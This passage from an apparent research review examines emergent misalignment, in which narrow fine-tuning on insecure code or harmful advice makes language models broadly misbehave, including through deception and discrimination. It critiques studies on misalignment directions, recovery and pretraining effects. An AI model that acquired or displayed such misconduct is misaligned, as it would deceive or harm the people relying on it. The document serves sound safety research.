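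The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts a single answer. The researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which removes much of the noise, and they reported the layer with the strongest correlation. The pattern still fits the theory of a single layer's weight update, but the distance measure doesn't use variance. A prompt can be close to the training data even in a model whose activations hardly vary along the direction in which training moves them.

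A 2026 study by Soligo, Turner and colleagues comes closer to the idea of a line of least resistance. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, it found that models reach general misalignment much more easily than misalignment confined to the training topic, judging by the efficiency and stability of the two solutions. But a solution can be easy to reach for reasons other than variance, for example because one direction works for every training example.

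### Effects of data format and answer length

Two critiques from 2026 question how general the effect is. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic opinions as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. This reduced misconduct by an average of 52.5 per cent across models and datasets. They also computed a misalignment direction for each fine-tuned model and compared the directions within two base models.

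| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic opinions | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic opinions as code | −0.12 |

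The six cosines are high only when both datasets are written as conversation, whereas all six should be high if one high-variance direction dominated the response. Even the same medical content gave a noticeably different direction when written as code. Noise may explain some of the low values, since a model that rarely misbehaves gives a poor estimate of its misalignment direction.

Removing directions from activations gave a similar result. In the OLMo model trained on medical advice, removing its own misalignment direction cut the rate of misconduct from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.3 per cent. Removing a random direction as a control would show whether that increase is specific to the insecure-code direction.

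Li and colleagues also argue that emergent misalignment isn't the adoption of an evil persona. When they instructed models to be evil without fine-tuning them, they found almost no average relationship between misconduct and distance from the training data. But the values ranged widely, from −0.66 in OLMo to 0.69 in Gemma, and the OLMo figure is about the same as after fine-tuning. A persona account also allows misconduct to vary across prompts, because training could make a malicious character more likely mainly on prompts that resemble the training data.

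The other critique concerns recovery. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples suppressed misconduct in a model trained on insecure code, which might suggest that the model had kept its assistant persona and could return to it. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to restore good conduct, and later risky examples hardly affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

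Rao and colleagues also tracked the direction of the LoRA weights during training, because earlier work had linked a sudden turn to the start of misconduct. They saw such a turn in the first round of training but not in later ones. They reproduced emergent misalignment, so their results weaken claims about sudden onset and easy recovery more than the claim that narrow training has broad effects. They relied mainly on one model and eight test questions.

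Neither critique seems to have received a direct reply, but a later benchmark addresses some of the same doubts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. The study measured eight kinds of misconduct with 3,202 questions, left out questions about the training data's subject, and checked separately for loss of ability. For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misconduct. The format of the prompts can therefore change the size of the effect, as Li and colleagues found, but can't produce it without bad answers.

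Domingues and colleagues also found that models with the same overall rate of misconduct could differ greatly in the kind of misconduct, such as more deception in one and more discrimination in another. A single dominant direction would produce the same mixture in different amounts. This is only partial evidence against such a direction, because their comparison includes different base models, and each could have its own dominant direction. Comparing the effects of different datasets on the same base model would be a better test.

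### Changing what the model saw in pretraining

The most direct way to test whether pretraining shapes these side effects is to change the pretraining data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) did this with a model the size of GPT-2 small and an artificial language. Each prompt came from one of ten domains, which stand in for topics, and asked for one of 12 tasks. Every task had two valid kinds of answer, such as the first or last step of a sequence. The paper labelled one kind "aligned" and the other "misaligned", although neither is harmful.

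They pretrained models on different mixtures of the two kinds and then used SFT to make the aligned answer the default everywhere. Finally, they trained each model to give the misaligned answer in one domain and task, and measured how often it then gave the misaligned answer for the same task in other domains. The table shows how much this rate increased.

| Task | 32.5% misaligned answers in pretraining | 100% misaligned answers in pretraining |
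|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 15–18% | 15–18% |
| Hardest | about 7% | about 15% |

The mixture hardly affected the spread for the easiest task but roughly doubled it for the hardest. The spread also grew from 20 to 37 per cent of the change in the training domain, so more effective training in the last round doesn't fully explain the result. In a related experiment, misalignment spread further from tasks the model had learned well than from tasks it had learned poorly.

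Pretraining therefore affects how far a side effect spreads, but variance explains this effect poorly here. If a share p of the answers are misaligned, the variance between aligned and misaligned answers is p(1 − p). This is 0.22 for the first mixture and zero for the second, in which all answers are of the same kind. Yet on the hardest task, the side effect spread about twice as far in the model pretrained on the second mixture.

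The amount of earlier exposure to misaligned answers fits the result better. A simpler possibility also fits better: a model pretrained only on misaligned answers learned the aligned ones in a brief later stage, which further training could easily undo. Varying the share of misaligned answers around 50 per cent would separate exposure from variance more cleanly, because above 50 per cent exposure keeps rising while variance falls.
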